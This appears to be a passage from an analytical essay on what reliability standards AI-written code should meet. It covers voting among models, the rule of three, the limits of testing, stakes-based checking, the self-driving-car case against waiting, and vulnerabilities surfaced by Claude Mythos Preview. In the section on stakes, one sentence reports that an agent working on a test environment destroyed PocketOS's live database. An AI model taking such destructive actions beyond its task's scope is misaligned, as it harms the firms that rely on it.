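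One possible defence is to have several models write the same function and use whichever answer most of them give. When Ron and colleagues tried every combination of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and without it the average was about 173, so voting helped much less with the faults that many programs shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar with 12 mostly small or old models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, but no mixture of models did better than the best model by itself. The increase was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model had written all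 five programs.

Software also had shared faults before AI began writing it. Thousands of firms can use the same faulty library, and CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers at once. But a library has a name, a version number and a maintainer who can tell everyone to update. When a model has written the same fault separately into a thousand firms' code, no one has a list of those firms. The model's maker can train the next version not to repeat the fault, but that doesn't fix the code already in use.

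This is a good argument for a higher standard, but it gives an individual firm little reason to adopt one, because the firm's chance of a crash on 31 January is the same whether or not 999 others would crash too. The demand for a higher standard would have to come from someone who bears the losses of many firms, such as a regulator, an insurer or a cloud provider.

### A short record

An agent that has never broken the billing code may be very reliable, or it may have had few chances to break it. Surgeons have the same problem when they report that a type of operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

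The rule is easy to derive. If each change has a probability *p* of being faulty, the chance that *n* independent changes are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

This works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes are faulty, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 changes in a row with no faults, or about 4,700 with only one. The changes also have to resemble the ones the agent will make in future, and someone has to notice every fault.

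Suppose the firm with the customer list makes 20 billing changes a week. It would need almost three years to collect 3,000, and would have changed models several times by then. In the five months or so between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, it would have seen about 430 changes, from which it could conclude at best that fewer than about 7 in 1,000 are faulty.

The firm has to judge how much of the old version's record should count for a new one. Some of it should, since successive versions usually have a lot in common, but not all, because new versions can be worse in some ways, as Mythos 5 was in one of Anthropic's tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using earlier evidence openly when no failure has yet occurred, instead of choosing assumptions that look cautious but ignore it. Suppose the firm decides that five sound changes by the old model are worth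 one by the new. A record of 3,000 then counts as 600, and the new model needs 2,400 more to reach 3,000. The ratio should depend on how often past upgrades have broken things that used to work.

A firm can also rebuild part of the record overnight by having the new model redo hundreds of old code changes. The results will overstate its reliability if it has seen the original changes, or if the firm's tests miss the model's mistakes.

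Like a new model, a new engineer starts without a record at the firm. Firms don't require new engineers to make 3,000 perfect changes before they can work on the billing code. Colleagues review their work closely until they know what to expect, and the same treatment seems right for a new model. A short record is a reason to check more, but not to require a lower fault rate than the firm requires of people.

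### Where testing runs out

For some software, no feasible track record would be long enough to demonstrate the required reliability. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-critical system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

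Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the trend doesn't help nearly enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and waiting for the last of those faults to appear would take about 340,000 years.

Multiplying the failure rates of several versions can also overstate the reliability of a system that combines them, because the versions may share mistakes. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, a system that takes a majority vote will fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if a shared mistake makes two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system will fail over 300 times as often as calculated, and a year of testing would most likely not reveal the mistake. Independence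 seems an especially poor assumption for agents that all choose the wrong circle.

It is hard to show that software is very reliable, whoever wrote it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

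Nobody can measure whether AI-written flight software is as reliable as human-written flight software, because experiments can compare development methods only at much lower levels of reliability than flight software needs. "At least as good as people" is therefore a usable standard for a billing system but not for a flight controller. Aviation regulators already rely mostly on evidence about how engineers built and checked the software. They will have to decide how much of that evidence still applies to AI-written code, and whether formal proofs can replace what doesn't.

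### A standard set by the stakes

A throwaway script needs very different evidence from a flight controller. The expected cost of a change is its fault rate times the damage a fault would do, plus the cost of checking. Suppose a quick look costs €5 and leaves 5% of an agent's changes faulty, while a thorough check costs €200 and leaves 1% faulty. The thorough check is then worth its cost only if a fault would do more than about €4,900 of damage.

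| Change | Damage from a fault | Expected cost with a quick look | Expected cost with a thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that sorts holiday photos | €50 | €7.50 | €200.50 |
| A routine that bills every customer | €100,000 | €5,005 | €1,200 |

The thorough check is worth paying for when a fault would cost more than (200 − 5) / (0.05 − 0.01) = €4,875. The firm wastes almost €200 if it checks the script thoroughly, but it risks losing thousands if it doesn't do the same for the billing routine.

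Whether a person or an AI wrote the code matters here only because it affects the fault rate and how well the firm knows that rate. Suppose an agent has made 100 changes of one kind without a fault. By the rule of three, its true fault rate could still be as high as 3%. The expected damage could then be as high as €1.50 per change for changes like the photo script, which isn't worth investigating, and €3,000 for the billing routine. An agent's short record therefore justifies a lot of extra checking when the stakes are high and hardly any when they are low. This is a more sensible rule than a stricter standard for everything AI writes.

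The expected-cost calculation understates the risk of losses large enough to ruin a firm. A 0.1% chance of losing €10 million has an expected cost of €10,000, but a small firm should pay more than that to avoid it. The calculation also relies on estimates of the stakes, which can be wrong or become outdated. A script written for one afternoon may still be running the payroll three years later, and the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had worked well on an older rocket. With agents, the stakes also depend on what the agent can access while it works. PocketOS lost its live database to an agent that was working on a test environment.

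A standard based on stakes is probably the best of the four, but it works only if someone outside the team can challenge how the team has classified the seriousness of a failure. An aircraft maker's classification of its software is seen by a regulator, but in most firms the team that decides the classification also wants to ship the software.

### The case against waiting

Demanding too much evidence can also do harm, as researchers have argued about self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and Groves. In the model, letting Americans buy cars 10% safer than the average driver from 2020 saved about 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators held the cars back until they were nearly perfect, in 2040. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves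 ran. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse headed a company developing self-driving vehicles at the time.

Crash data from real driverless cars has since given the argument some support. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes serious enough that people would usually report them to the police. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the US association of state highway safety offices complained that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

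The closest parallel in software is a known security hole that no engineer has time to fix. If an agent could fix it today, requiring a person to write the fix would leave customers exposed until an engineer was free. The argument against waiting is much weaker for new features. People keep driving while they wait for safer cars, and some of them die, but a firm waiting for a better supplier export usually does without it. The firm can also have an agent write the code now and check it before anyone relies on it, so it seldom has to choose between using AI unchecked and not using it at all.

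In RAND's account, self-driving cars become safer largely by driving more miles, but AI developers can train coding agents on millions of tasks without any firm relying on the results. Early adoption will probably improve agents somewhat, by exposing failures that nobody had thought to test for, but less than RAND expected it to improve cars.

The argument also requires someone to know that AI has passed the human level. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. This is the rule of three again, applied to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

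IIHS's comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles. That is enough to compare ordinary crash rates, but even if nobody had died in those miles, the true death rate could still have been more than five times the human one. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Likewise, an agent's good record on websites may be a poor guide to how it handles billing.

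Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which lets others calculate a crash rate, but few software firms even record the faults that reach their users. Without that record, a firm can't know whether waiting to adopt AI is doing it any harm. Nobody has yet compared the latest models with engineers on the same real work, so for most tasks the claim that AI already introduces fewer faults is still a guess.

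Kalra thought the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. Selling them as soon as they beat the average driver would be risky, because one bad crash could turn the public against all of them. Kalra and Paddock recommended trials, with rules that change as the results come in. For a software firm, that would mean reducing supervision of AI-written code for one kind of change at a time, and restoring it if faults increase.

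### When human-written code is the less trusted kind

Kalra and Paddock call human drivers' safety record a moving target because US road deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013. Software engineers' record is also changing, partly because of AI.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the bugs the model found had survived for years in heavily tested software, so people must have written much of the faulty code, and their tests and reviews had missed the faults.

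The increase is an imperfect measure of the model's ability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl's developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Epoch AI takes the small result as a sign that earlier AI had found most of the vulnerabilities.

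So an unscanned program no longer deserves as much trust as curl, even if it is the same age and equally careful people wrote it. Attackers can use such models as well as defenders. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's larger advance was in writing exploits, the programs that turn a known flaw into a break-in, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. A hole that was safe because no one had the skill or patience to use it may not stay safe for long. If the firm with the customer list has a ten-year-old login page that no AI has examined, that page may now be a bigger risk than a new one that an agent wrote and other models tried to break into.

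Engineers' code also improves when AI checks it, which makes the human standard harder for AI to meet and gives firms a reason to apply the same checks to AI-written and human-written code. Security scans won't find every kind of mistake, though. They would miss a late fee that counts calendar days instead of working days, because that error gives an attacker nothing to exploit.
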